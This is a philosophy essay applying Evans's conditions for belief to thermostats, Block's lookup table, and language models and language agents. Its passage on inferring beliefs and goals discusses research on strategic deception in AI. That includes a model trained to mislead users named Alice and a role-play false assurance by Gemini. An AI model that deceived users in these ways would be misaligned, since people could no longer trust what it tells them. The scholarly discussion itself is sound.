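In McCarthy's description, the state of believing that the room is too cold always sends the same message to the furnace. This state looks like one of Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations, which report and command at once. But a thermostat also has a dial. Suppose its metal coil has bent to the position it takes at 18 degrees. If the dial is at 20, the heat comes on, and if someone turns the dial to 15, it goes off. The coil is in the same state in both cases, but its effect on the furnace changes as soon as the goal does. If each setting of the dial is a different desire, the coil meets a minimal version of the many-projects condition.

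One could reply that every setting expresses the same desire, for a certain warmth, but a critic could then say that a rat's hunger and thirst are both desires for nourishment. The mediation condition gives a firmer answer, because the thermostat has no other information that could alter what the coil does. It calls for heat even when the window is open, the house is empty or the furnace has broken down. Since Evans thought both conditions essential, the thermostat does not have beliefs by his test.

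Dennett imagines improving the thermostat gradually. He gives it an eye to spot shivering occupants, an ear, and enough geography to infer that a house in Winnipeg in December is probably cold. These additions give the device more ways to detect that the room is cold, but they don't change the verdict by themselves, because Evans's conditions concern what a state leads to. Running a second wire from the coil to an alarm that warns of freezing pipes doesn't change the verdict either, because the coil then has two effects but both are fixed.

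Suppose the device also records whether the furnace works and whether anyone is home. When the room is cold and someone is home, it lights the furnace, or switches on an electric heater if the furnace is broken. If the house is empty, it does nothing. The effect of its temperature reading now depends on other information. This is a modest form of mediation, though an engineer could have wired in a separate response for each of the four combinations.

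The result is different for a device that can work out what to do from its records and whatever aim it has. Its owner might tell it, for the first time, that she wants some dough to rise at 25 degrees as cheaply as possible. It has readings of 19 degrees for the kitchen and 25 for the airing cupboard, so it recommends the cupboard. If she asks which window someone has left open, it picks the one in the room where the temperature is falling fastest. Nobody built either use into the device. Its readings satisfy both of Evans's conditions, although it may have fewer sensors than a device whose readings fail them.

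Dennett sees "no magic moment" at which a gradually improved thermostat first really represents its surroundings. An engineer could introduce planning gradually, so there may well be borderline devices, but an ordinary thermostat clearly fails the test. Dennett was also interested in what a device's states are about, which is a separate question. The same simple thermostat could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about it makes its states concern heat in particular. As it gains sensors and uses, it would suit fewer other jobs. A device could pass Evans's test while its states were still not about anything very specific.

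In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett gives another reason for treating animals and thermostats differently. An animal may seek food in many ways, prompted by different sights and smells, and probably no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. Saying that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get food shows what those cases have in common. In a simple thermostat, one mechanism explains every occasion on which the switch closes, so we don't need to attribute a belief to show what those occasions have in common.

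### Block's table of conversations

Ned Block's best-known example is harder to exclude, because the machine in it behaves as flexibly as a person. Block was criticizing a view of intelligence that grew out of Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Block points out in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum had written a program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed a sentence containing "father", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private.

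Block therefore considered a stricter definition that doesn't depend on a judge. Under this definition, a system is intelligent in conversation if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say to it.

Block then described a machine that would meet the definition without thinking. Its programmers write down every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines so far and types the fourth. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence of its own.

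Nobody could build Block's lookup table. Even if the judge had only 1,000 remarks to choose from and spoke 20 times, he could produce 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, different series of remarks, while the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. But Block needed only to show that sensible replies and intelligence are different things.

To apply this to belief, suppose a similar table controls a robot, with an action listed for every series of sights and sounds it could encounter. Someone tells the robot that a stew contains poison. It keeps the stew from a guest, puts some down for the mice, and takes a little every day if it has heard that small doses make one immune. If it then hears that the poison is in the soup instead, all of this changes at once. A test like moving the cheese in the maze, which could expose an agent with a separate row for each goal, couldn't expose this robot, because its table also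 has rows for every piece of news.

The robot passes a *behavioural* version of Evans's test, which requires only that a system's actions would change in the right way if its aims or information changed. A *functional* version also requires that the same internal state help cause these different actions, and that its effects depend on the system's other states. Evans's words support the functional version, because he said that a belief serves many projects and understood a disposition as an inner state that causes the relevant responses.

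No state of the robot seems to meet this requirement. Each row of the table produces only one action. A better candidate is the robot's place in the table just after it hears about the stew, since everything it does afterwards depends on that place. But the place corresponds to everything that has happened to the robot. If someone had first mentioned the weather, the robot would be at a different place with different rows, and nothing inside it would explain why it protects the guest in both cases. It also has no separate states through which the news about the stew could have its effect. It resembles the speaker of Evans's toy language who has a hundred separate dispositions.

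The rows about guests and mice do have a common cause, but it is in the programmers, who used their own belief that poison kills to fill in both sets.

Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence but thinks its linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processes, shows this. He compares it to a suitor who recites love poetry that another man whispers to him. But the comparison seems to help Block, because the suitor may say exactly what a poet would say and still not count as one because of where his words come from. If the source of his words is part of his behaviour, Ben-Yami and Block may disagree mainly about what "behaviour" means.

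### Finding one state behind many uses

The functional test needs evidence about causes inside the system. An investigator could look for a state that seems to carry the information that the stew is poisonous, alter it, and see what else changes. Changing the row about mice in the robot's lookup table will stop it from baiting them but not from protecting the guest. In a system with a single record of the poison, altering that record should change both actions. The investigator should then alter other information in the system, such as whether mice are immune, to check that the record's effects depend on it. Injuries and new learning can serve as cruder versions of these experiments, as in Evans's proposals for studying a speaker's grasp of words.

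A system's size is also evidence about how it produces its responses. Dennett pointed out that a ten per cent increase in the inputs a machine must handle tends to multiply its internal complexity. A brain is finite but copes with endless new situations, so it can't store a separate answer for each. He thought this was a good but inconclusive reason to look for something like a language in the brain. Evans's test requires only the weaker conclusion that some states contribute to many responses. But size doesn't show which states these are, or whether they are beliefs. Weizenbaum's small program used the same few rules for many responses, but none of those rules was a belief about a user's father.

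Requiring evidence of this kind doesn't rule out creatures unlike us. Block imagines Martians who talk and act as we do but whose minds work differently. One species might reason directly with English sentences, while the other first translates them into an artificial language that makes their logic plain. He thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that the Martians were intelligent. They could still pass the functional test, since a record in either language could guide many actions, whereas the robot fails because it has no such record.

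### Whether beliefs must be stored representations

Eric Schwitzgebel, a dispositionalist, thinks that believing something is a matter of having the right dispositions, so he sees no need to look for a stored record of the belief. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), he says that someone who believes there is beer in the fridge is disposed to go to the fridge if she wants a beer and to feel surprised if there is none. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* also includes dispositions to draw conclusions, such as that there is something in the fridge. Because he includes feelings, he can deny that the lookup-table robot believes anything if it would feel no surprise. But if the robot had all the right dispositions, including the feelings, its use of a table would not count against its having the belief.

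Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, reply that dispositionalism leaves out what explains the dispositions. A fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it. They argue that a disposition to go to the fridge likewise doesn't move anyone until some mental event triggers it. Schwitzgebel accepts that beliefs serve as premises in reasoning, and in reasoning some beliefs cause others. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that if stored representations do the causing, a theory that relies on them is really a form of representationalism.

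They also cite a card-sorting experiment that Jerome Bruner and colleagues published in 1956. People told to pick out the spades and clubs were much faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to pick out the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, although these are the same cards. On a representationalist account, the two groups had different inner sentences about their task, and the sentences with negations took longer to use. A dispositionalist can describe the difference in speed but has more trouble explaining it.

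Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer the old objection that nobody could store endless beliefs about the number of planets by appealing to how quickly people agree to a claim. Someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets should agree to that faster than to the claim that there are fewer than 127, which she has to infer. They explain conflicted people, such as the academic Juliet, by supposing that they store contradictory beliefs in separate places.

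They would also define belief partly by laws that psychologists discover about how beliefs change. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people do a dull task, turning knobs, and then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell others it was fun. Those who got $1 later said they had enjoyed the task more than those who got $20 did. The usual explanation is that $20 seemed a good enough reason to lie but $1 did not, so people who had lied for $1 could go on thinking well of themselves only by coming to believe that the task had been fun.

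In an earlier post, *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism* (2016), Schwitzgebel answers that cognitive science is too unsettled to justify committing to any particular inner structure. He says he will give up dispositionalism if scientists ever find the structure that a person has whenever she believes that her daughter is at school. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, he adds that representationalists have trouble specifying which representations cause any particular action.

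Evans's test requires less than Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum do, because the common cause could be either an inner sentence or part of an inner map. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that moving a mountain on a map changes its distance from everything else at once, without further inference. Bruner's result suggests that the form of a belief affects how quickly people can use it, not that every belief must be a sentence. If belief required the need for self-justification that Festinger and Carlsmith found, a Martian who calmly accepted that it had lied for a dollar might have no beliefs, which is the sort of chauvinism Block wanted to avoid.

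Schwitzgebel's point about causes is a more serious problem for the functional test. A woman who moves a tin of poisoned food away from her dog may be relying on thousands of overlapping states, none of which is simply the belief that the food is poisonous. An investigator could count a pattern spread across many of these states as a single state, as long as altering it changed all the relevant actions together. If there were no such pattern, the investigator would have to give up either the functional test or the claim that the woman has the belief.

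### Whether a believer must be conscious

Block's table is a problem only for behavioural tests, but another of his examples is also a problem for Evans's test. *Troubles with Functionalism* uses "liberalism" for the mistake of ascribing mental properties to things that lack them. Block accuses functionalists of this mistake, which they themselves find in behaviourism. He imagines a body that looks and acts like a person's but is run by a crowd of tiny people who together copy the organization of a human mind. Some state of the crowd plays the same role as a woman's belief that her food is poisonous. Like her belief, it can serve many different projects, and its effects depend on the system's other states, so it passes the functional test. If the crowd as a whole has no mind, then something can pass the test without having beliefs.

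According to Block, functionalists often reply that if a friend turned out to be such a creature, they would still regard him as intelligent, since what is inside him makes no difference to what he does or would do. Block points out that his table undermines this reply, because what is inside the machine makes no difference to its behaviour either. Functionalists can instead reply that the friend has the internal organization the table lacks. The whole creature can believe that the food is poisonous even if none of the tiny people knows anything about the poison, just as the woman can believe it although no single nerve cell in her brain knows about it.

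Many people would still hesitate to say that the creature has beliefs, probably because they doubt that it feels anything. Their doubt matters if belief requires a disposition to feel conviction, as Smithies holds. Block's discussion of pretending suggests a way to separate the question of belief from the question of feeling. A good actor can behave as if he were in pain without being in pain, but it is hard to see how someone who couldn't reason could pretend to reason well. A lookup table can produce the same behavior as a good reasoner, but it has none of the organization that reasoning involves. Belief seems closer to reasoning than to pain in this respect, and most of a person's beliefs are unfelt at any given moment.

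McCarthy instead explains consciousness in terms of belief. He takes being aware of something to be believing certain sentences, so a self-aware machine is one with the right beliefs about itself. A simple machine might always be able to observe or control certain things, such as the positions of its joints. A more advanced one would represent itself as an object with a location, then as one actor among others, and finally as something that has beliefs and wants. On his account, the thermostat believes that the room is too cold but doesn't believe that it has this belief. This makes consciousness something an engineer could build, but it doesn't answer the critic's question of whether the machine would feel anything.

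A critic might instead require that what happens matter to the believer. Evans already requires this in one sense, because he holds that a belief must serve desires. The device that advised on the dough weighs warmth against cost, so a change in the price of fuel could change its advice. If the critic means that the device must be upset when the dough fails to rise, no experiment that changes its aims or information will settle whether it is. Likewise, Dickinson's experiments show that a rat can use what it knows about a lever to satisfy its hunger, but not that hunger feels like anything to the rat.

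## Whether a language model's text output serves one purpose or many

Given some text, a language model calculates how likely each possible token, a word or piece of a word, is to come next. A program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building up a reply token by token. Developers first train the model on existing text, adjusting its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. They usually then train it further to produce replies that people rate highly.

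One could object that a language model has no beliefs because it uses its information for only one purpose, predicting text. Whatever it stores about poison or geography helps it predict any number of texts, but that is still one purpose, much as tacit knowledge of a word serves one purpose when it helps a speaker understand any number of sentences.

### Shanahan on predicting text

Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) comes close to this objection. He grants that predicting text is "extraordinarily versatile", since people use it to summarize news, write screenplays, solve puzzles and translate, but says that in every application the model is "doing just that one thing".

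In Shanahan's main example, Alice asks her friend Bob, and then a chatbot, which country is south of Rwanda. Both answer Burundi. He thinks that Bob knows this but the model inside the chatbot does not, because the model has only worked out which words are likely to follow Alice's question in the sort of text people write. Similarly, someone can know that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", even though "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state anything that could be known.

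The nursery rhyme shows that a model can predict words when there is no fact to know, but it may still rely on facts to predict other words. Bob could complete both the rhyme and the sentence about Rwanda, and he would need some geography only for the second.

Shanahan withholds the word "belief" mainly for a different reason. He thinks a believer must be able to revise its beliefs in light of evidence from the world it shares with others, and a simple chatbot can't walk over to a pot and see whether there is water in it. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he denies that he meant to reduce these systems to "just" predictors. He was concerned with when the word "belief" is appropriate. He finds it misleading for a bare model, which does nothing until some program runs it, but increasingly appropriate for a chatbot, a system that can also take in images, fetch web pages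 or run code, and one that controls a robot. He therefore does not rule out beliefs in a system built on text prediction.

### Training, output and purpose

The objection runs together the task developers trained the model on, the form of its output and the purposes that the output serves.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) argues that we can't infer how a system performs a task just from knowing that it was trained on it. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and in the process people came to track the truth about many things. A model might likewise keep track of which sentences are true because this helps it predict text. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of a physics textbook, whose next words are easier to predict with some grasp of physics.

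One could also say that a model only multiplies numbers. Downes, Forber and Grzankowski (2024) point out in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that people who call it a text predictor have already gone beyond that description, because they have considered what the training rewarded. They argue that the same sort of thinking gives reasons to describe the model as more than a text predictor.

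Shanahan holds that training on people's ratings changes little. The model still produces likely words, but now ones that raters would approve of. He imagines training a model from scratch on ratings alone, with an astronomical number of raters and geological amounts of time. The raters would see random tokens at first and favour any fragment that made sense, until the model could do what an ordinary one does. He concludes that the finished model matters more than how it was trained. This seems right, but it weakens the one-behaviour objection. If training for prediction and training for approval could produce much the same model, we can't tell what purposes its states serve just from the task it was trained on.

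We can infer little about what purposes a language model's output serves from the fact that it is all text. Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why a person who acted only by producing text could not have beliefs and desires. Such a person could still order mouse poison, warn a neighbour or ruin an enemy. Evans's test counts the desires that a state can serve, so it doesn't matter that she would do all of these things by typing. Wright similarly observed that knowing what a sentence means can lead someone to assent, lie or keep quiet.

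Suppose that some state inside a model carries the information that Burundi is south of Rwanda. It could contribute to at least four quite different pieces of text:

- **An answer:** Alice asks which country is south of Rwanda, and the model outputs "Burundi".
- **A plan:** a driver in Rwanda wants to reach Zambia but has no visa for Burundi. The model suggests going east into Tanzania before turning south.
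- **A computer program:** a teacher asks for code that draws a map. The model writes code that puts Burundi below Rwanda on the screen, although no line of it says which country is further south.
- **A lie told in a role:** in a detective game, the user is in Rwanda, chasing a thief who has fled to Burundi. The model plays the thief's sister. When the detective asks her the way to Burundi, she tells him to go north.

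The plan also depends on other information, as the mediation condition requires, because a visa would open up the route through Burundi. The lie depends on other information too, because the sister might do better to tell the detective the truth if he made it clear that he expected her to deceive him.

All four texts can be described as likely continuations, but everything a person does can likewise be described as a contraction of muscles, and people still act for many purposes. A better objection is that the four texts may have no common cause, since a lookup table could produce them all from separate rows. An investigator could test this by altering the state so that it carried the information that Burundi is north of Rwanda. If the state served all these purposes, the map would now put Burundi above Rwanda, the driver would no longer have to go round Burundi, and the sister would send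 the detective south instead of north. The change in her lie would be especially good evidence, because an alteration that merely made the model write "north" more often would not produce it.

### Where a model's desires could come from

Evans said that a belief must serve its owner's projects. An atlas helps people plan journeys, draw maps and mislead detectives, but these are its readers' projects, and only the readers combine what the atlas shows with what they want. Shanahan compares a bare model to an encyclopedia for a related reason, since an encyclopedia contains knowledge without knowing anything. A chatbot differs from an atlas because it does the combining itself. But Wright's question about semantic axioms still applies: which desire leads the chatbot to use its information in one way rather than another?

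Predicting text is a poor candidate for the single purpose of a model's output. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) compare the suggestion that a model wants to reduce its errors in training to saying that every animal wants to maximize its genetic fitness. Natural selection favoured animals with many descendants, but the animals themselves act from hunger or fear.

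Goldstein and Levinstein raise the possibility that training on ratings instead produces a stable desire to please the user. The model's information could still serve many purposes, because a general desire can lead to many narrower ones. A waiter who wants only to please his customers will use what he knows about the fish to recommend it to one customer and warn another who is allergic. The rat's aversion is different because no change in the rat's other aims would give the aversion a new use.

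A user's instructions could also play the role of desires. When the driver asks for a route that avoids Burundi, her request changes what the model's information about Burundi leads it to write, much as turning a thermostat's dial changes what its coil does. The request comes from outside the model, but an experimenter can also cause a laboratory rat's hunger by withholding its food. Even if the request only tells the model what the user wants, and the model's own desire is to help, this makes little difference to Evans's test, because the same information still leads to different results as the aim changes.

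It is harder to say which aim the text serves when the model plays an assigned character. The thief's sister wants to protect her brother, while the user wants an entertaining game. Her lie serves both aims but deceives nobody, because the user knows it is part of the game. Smith and colleagues describe a test in which a model plays a secret service agent and the President asks the agent about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the agent give a false assurance and described his ramrod posture. It seems to have treated the request as a fiction-writing exercise, in which case the falsehood is no more a lie than an actor's lines are.

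### Inferring beliefs and goals together

Smith and colleagues say that an agent's beliefs, desires and actions are related, so an observer who knows any two can often work out the third. An observer can usually guess an animal's desires, since most animals want to feed, flee, fight or mate. A language model's beliefs and desires are both in doubt.

For example, a model might write that Burundi is north of Rwanda because it has the geography wrong and is trying to inform the user. Or it might have the geography right but be trying to mislead the user or writing a story. All three explanations fit the sentence equally well. The case of the woman who refused a meal had a similar problem, which we could resolve by seeing what she did about the mice.

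Ramsey's method is harder to apply to a language model. Smith and colleagues argue that a new prompt may change a model's beliefs as well as its aims, which would defeat the method. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, the instruction seemed to change what Gemini took itself to be rather than make it pretend. Bets don't help much either. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a model can't collect its winnings, and that nobody knows whether it would care about money if it could.

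Smith and colleagues also point out that a chatbot's actions are not clearly distinct from its statements. Someone who says that a stew is safe and then secretly pours it away has revealed what she thinks. If a chatbot writes that the stew is safe and later writes that it is poisonous, it is not obvious which sentence to trust. A model that runs software gives an observer more evidence, because what it does to a file may contradict what it writes to the user.

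In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever call their view the "Whole Hog Thesis" and regard ChatGPT as a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" that can know, believe, want and wonder. On their account, observers make sense of a chatbot by attributing a rich set of beliefs, desires and abilities to it all at once. Wright and Davidson would agree that beliefs come in systems. But two quite different sets of beliefs and desires may fit the same conversation, so the fit of one set is weak evidence that the chatbot has it.

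The alternatives become less plausible as the tasks become more varied. If a model gives the right answer, draws the map correctly, routes the driver sensibly and writes a lie that would mislead the detective, assuming that it has the geography right explains all four results. Someone who thinks it has the geography wrong needs a different explanation for each task, just as the sceptic in the mouse example had to invent a new liking for each choice.

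The same approach helps to distinguish deception from habit. Smith and colleagues, like Ward and colleagues before them, are concerned with strategic deception, which they describe as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to achieve a goal. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may seem to want its owner to think it needs the toilet, but it may just have learned that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it is probably acting from habit. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may also have acquired a habit, without any view about what Alice will think.

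### Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards

Because a chatbot's behaviour is such uncertain evidence, Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking inside the model for a representation of truth. This would be an internal mark of whether a sentence is true or false, perhaps with a degree of confidence, which the model then uses in producing its output. They set four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

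*Accuracy* requires the representation to mark sentences correctly as true or false, but only on subjects where we would expect the model to be right. *Coherence* requires the marks to be roughly consistent with one another. A model that marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. The representation should also cover combinations of sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". *Uniformity* requires the model to represent truth in the same way across subjects, such as cities and numbers. *Use* requires the representation to help determine the output in the way a belief would.

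Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that accuracy or coherence alone is enough to count a representation as a belief. A model's representation of what most Westerners believe would be coherent, and accurate on settled questions, without necessarily being the model's own belief. Herrmann and Levinstein also found that a method trained for accuracy on simple statements did much worse once the statements included the word "not".

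Only *use* is close to Evans's conditions. In one of their imagined examples, someone going out in the rain wants to stay dry and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. An investigator then alters the model's internal activity so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, the original representation was probably guiding its advice.

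This test changes the information but not the aim, so to apply the many-projects condition, the investigator could add a user with a different aim, such as a prankster who wants his friend to get soaked. The model should advise him to hide his friend's umbrella before the alteration but not after it. Herrmann and Levinstein make the related point that true beliefs would be as useful to a model with the goal of deceiving people as to one with the goal of telling them the truth, although the two models would write very different things.

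A representation could do well on Herrmann and Levinstein's standards and still serve only one purpose. They cite a study by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who asked a model whether statements were true or false and checked whether altering its supposed representations of truth spoiled its answers. A state that affected only such answers would be rather like the rat's aversion. It might be accurate, coherent and uniform across subjects, but it would play no part in planning a journey or drawing a map. Herrmann and Levinstein say that nobody yet has comprehensive tests of *use* across different tasks.

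Herrmann and Levinstein's other standards may exclude some states that Evans would count as beliefs. A model could use its information about Burundi in many ways but fail their uniformity standard because it represented truth quite differently for countries and for numbers. They admit that uniformity is a practical requirement, which makes beliefs easier for investigators to find. The accuracy standard is also partly practical. They start with true beliefs because these help explain why models perform well, and they hope to use the same methods later to find false ones.

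### Agents whose memories are English sentences

Some systems keep part of their information where anyone can read it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss programs they call language agents, in which a language model works with a file of written memories. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town built by Joon Sung Park and colleagues. Each inhabitant starts with a short life story that includes its goals. The program records each inhabitant's observations in that inhabitant's file as English sentences, then uses the language model to pick out the memories that matter, draw general conclusions from them and plan the day.

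One inhabitant's goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party. It met everyone in the town, invited them and asked what they would like to do, and their suggestions shaped the party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such an agent has beliefs and desires according to most of the main theories. A dispositionalist or interpretationist can point to its behaviour. For a representationalist, the sentences in its file have meanings and help to cause what it does, so its "language of thought" is English.

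Evans's test is unusually easy to apply to these agents because an experimenter can edit their memory file. Suppose an agent's memories include the sentence that its neighbour hates dancing. If the agent wants her to come to the party, it should plan a quiz. If the experimenter changes its goal to keeping her away, it should plan a dance. If he changes the sentence about the neighbour, its plan for each goal should change. If the agent behaves like this, the sentence meets both of Evans's conditions, and the experimenter knows exactly which state he has altered. The agent may fail to use the sentence because the program didn't select it as relevant, just as a person may forget to use a belief.

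The file contains only some of the agent's information, however. It may not include the fact that guests can't come to a party unless they know the date. The agent relies on the language model for that fact, so whether the agent believes it depends on what goes on inside the model, which is a harder question.

Some theories that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider are much less demanding than Evans's test. They quote Ruth Barcan Marcus's view that to believe something is to be disposed, given one's desires and circumstances, to act as if it were so. They think that on a view like hers, even a simple program that learns from rewards could have beliefs if it responded to changes around it in ways that promoted its goals. Evans's rat would count as a believer too, because her definition doesn't require a belief to serve more than one desire.

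### Who the believer would be

If a language model's states can pass Evans's test, it is still unclear what has the beliefs. It could be the trained model, one running conversation, or the character the model is playing.

The trained model is the same in every conversation, so its information about Burundi can contribute to thousands of projects. But it does nothing until a program runs it, and it has no aims except those its training or a prompt supplies. It also doesn't learn from its users, because developers normally fix its internal numbers before releasing it. Goldstein and Levinstein consider an argument based on the work of Grace Helton, who holds that people believe only what they can give up in the face of strong evidence. On this view, a finished model's stored information could not be a belief.

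They reply that a model can still revise its answers within a conversation, because new information from a user changes the model's temporary activity. They suggest that a model might therefore have occurrent beliefs during a conversation even if it has no standing ones. This would make it an unusual believer, since nearly all of a person's beliefs are standing. But the driver can tell a chatbot that the border is closed and get a different route in the same conversation, and the mediation condition requires this sort of sensitivity.

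Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest treating each conversation as a separate agent, to answer what they think may be the most serious objection to crediting models with beliefs. A small change in a prompt's wording can make a model behave so differently that it is hard to see the model as pursuing any stable goal. But if a chatbot writes poetry on Monday and plays chess on Tuesday, perhaps Monday's agent cares about poetry and Tuesday's about winning. This explains the instability but seems to give each agent only one project. The suggestion is compatible with Evans's test only because he was concerned with what a state could do. If Tuesday's agent would use the same knowledge of chess to lose gracefully to a child when asked, that knowledge serves more than one aim.

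Another proposed explanation is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its changeable statements don't always reflect what it believes. That may sometimes be true. But if any inconsistent statement can be explained as a lie, no conversation could count against a claim about what the model believes, so this explanation needs evidence from inside the model or from its other behaviour.

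Shanahan notes that people can more safely describe a chatbot in human terms if they think of it as playing a role. In the detective game, the thief's sister believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda, and this belief guides what she does within the story, but she believes it only in the way a character in a novel does. The model's information about Burundi explains why she lies so well, much as the programmers' belief about poison explained the behaviour of the robot with the lookup table. A model can also play someone who thinks the Earth is flat, and it will need accurate information about the Earth to write his mistakes convincingly.

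The character is harder to separate from whatever is playing it when the character is the helpful assistant that users normally meet. A novelist acts on her own beliefs outside her books. If a model always wrote as the same assistant, and the same information guided everything the assistant wrote, the model would have no other behaviour that could show it believed something different.

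## Measurements of belief-like behaviour in language models

Ramsey's method infers how strongly a person believes something from her choices as the prizes change. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) applies a similar method to nine language models. It tests whether a single number, representing the probability a model assigns to something, can predict the model's answers to many different questions about the same case.

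The study used three kinds of case, with 500 of each. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile, and the unknown is whether he has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, and the unknown is whether a certain player is a werewolf. Players in this game try to work out from discussion and votes which of them are secretly werewolves. In the third, the model reads a description of two versions of a social science survey, and the unknown is whether version A will get a higher average response than version B.

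### Sixteen questions about each case

Smolin and Wilder put 16 questions to each model about every case, each in a separate prompt. The model had to give a probability between 0 and 1 for one question, pick one of five ratings, such as "somewhat likely", for two, and decide between two options for the other 13. One of those 13 questions was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient for kidney disease, and the other 12 stated the stakes.

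They described each set of stakes in three equivalent ways. For example, one prompt tells the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%. Another says that missing a sick patient costs four times as much as screening a healthy one. A third offers a bet that gains 4 points if the patient is sick and loses 1 point if he isn't. If p is the probability of disease, the bet is worth

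4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1,

which is positive when p is above 0.2. Weighing the two possible errors gives the same result. In general, a gain of r points corresponds to a threshold of 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder used gains of 2, 4, 9 and 19, which correspond to thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

One of the patients is a 70-year-old man with no diabetes or high blood pressure. A model that estimates his risk at 15% should screen him when the threshold is 5% or 10%, but not when it is 20% or 33.3%. It should also accept the bets that gain 19 or 9 points and decline the other two.

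Smolin and Wilder did not expect any model to be this exact. They treated its belief as a latent variable, a quantity that an observer can't see but can estimate from its effects, as an examiner estimates a pupil's ability from her answers to many questions. They called this quantity z and let it run from 0 to 1. For each decision, they assumed that

log[P / (1 − P)] = α + β log[z / (1 − z)],

where P is the probability that the model says yes. The number β must be positive, so a higher z always makes a yes more likely. Together, α and β fix the value of z at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and β also fixes how sharply its answers change around that point. Suppose that this point is 0.2. If β is 4, the model says yes about 4% of the time when z is 0.1 and about 90% of the time when z is 0.3. If β is 0.5, the figures are 40% and 57%, so the model's decisions depend only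 weakly on z. A similar formula covers the ratings, and another treats the stated probability as a noisy reading of z.

Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β for each question from most of the cases and kept a fifth for testing. In each test case, they inferred z from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the rest.

### Results for weak and strong models

The nine models ranged from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Smolin and Wilder first used the stated probability and the two ratings to predict the 13 decisions, and then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by how often two cases were ranked in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. For the most capable models, the scores were between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for about 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The weaker models scored much lower.

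Smolin and Wilder also tried using two latent numbers for each case instead of one, and more flexible curves in place of the formula above, but neither noticeably improved the predictions. For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the predictive success of all the other answers combined. It was less predictive for weaker models.

They also tested whether the predictions would transfer. For example, they estimated how a model responded to thresholds and costs, then predicted its bets without having seen it bet. They repeated the test with a new subject, and then with both a new subject and a new way of describing the stakes. Predictions for the most capable models stayed accurate, with ordering scores close to 1, and generally explained about 60% to 80% of the variation. An observer could therefore predict quite well how a strong model would bet on a survey, knowing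 only how it had handled patients and Werewolf players. Predictions for weaker models became much worse.

The weaker models often treated equivalent stakes differently. Many needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same choice under a stated threshold. Smolin and Wilder point out that risk aversion could explain this. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds they display, came closest to switching at the probabilities the prompts specified. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models may still have degrees of belief, since their decisions do vary with z, but ones that don't correspond directly to probabilities.

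### Branches of reasoning

Agreement among a model's answers doesn't prove that they have a common cause inside it. Suppose a model had 16 separate rules, one for each question, and each rule made it more likely to say yes about an older patient. Its answers would vary together, and one number would predict them all, even though the rules shared no state. The model would resemble the speaker of Evans's toy language who has a separate disposition for every sentence.

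Another of Smolin and Wilder's experiments helps with this problem by keeping the case the same. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five different passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases in each domain, without asking for a number. After each passage, they asked for a probability five times, which gave 750 answers per model in each domain. About half of the variation in the answers about a case came from differences between the passages. The patient's age can't explain this, since all five passages about a case were about the same patient.

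They next collected 20 passages for each case and asked all 16 questions after each one. Answers generally predicted each other better when they followed the same passage than when they followed different passages, sometimes much better. Answers that followed different passages still predicted each other to some extent, presumably because every run of a model draws on the same training.

Smolin and Wilder use this result to ask whether a belief belongs to the trained model or to one running conversation. The result also matters for the functional version of Evans's test, because the passage of reasoning is a common cause of many decisions. The passage plays a similar role to the memory file in Smallville, and an experimenter could edit it in the same way. However, it contains many statements, and Smolin and Wilder did not edit individual statements to see which decisions would follow.

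### How much of Evans's test this covers

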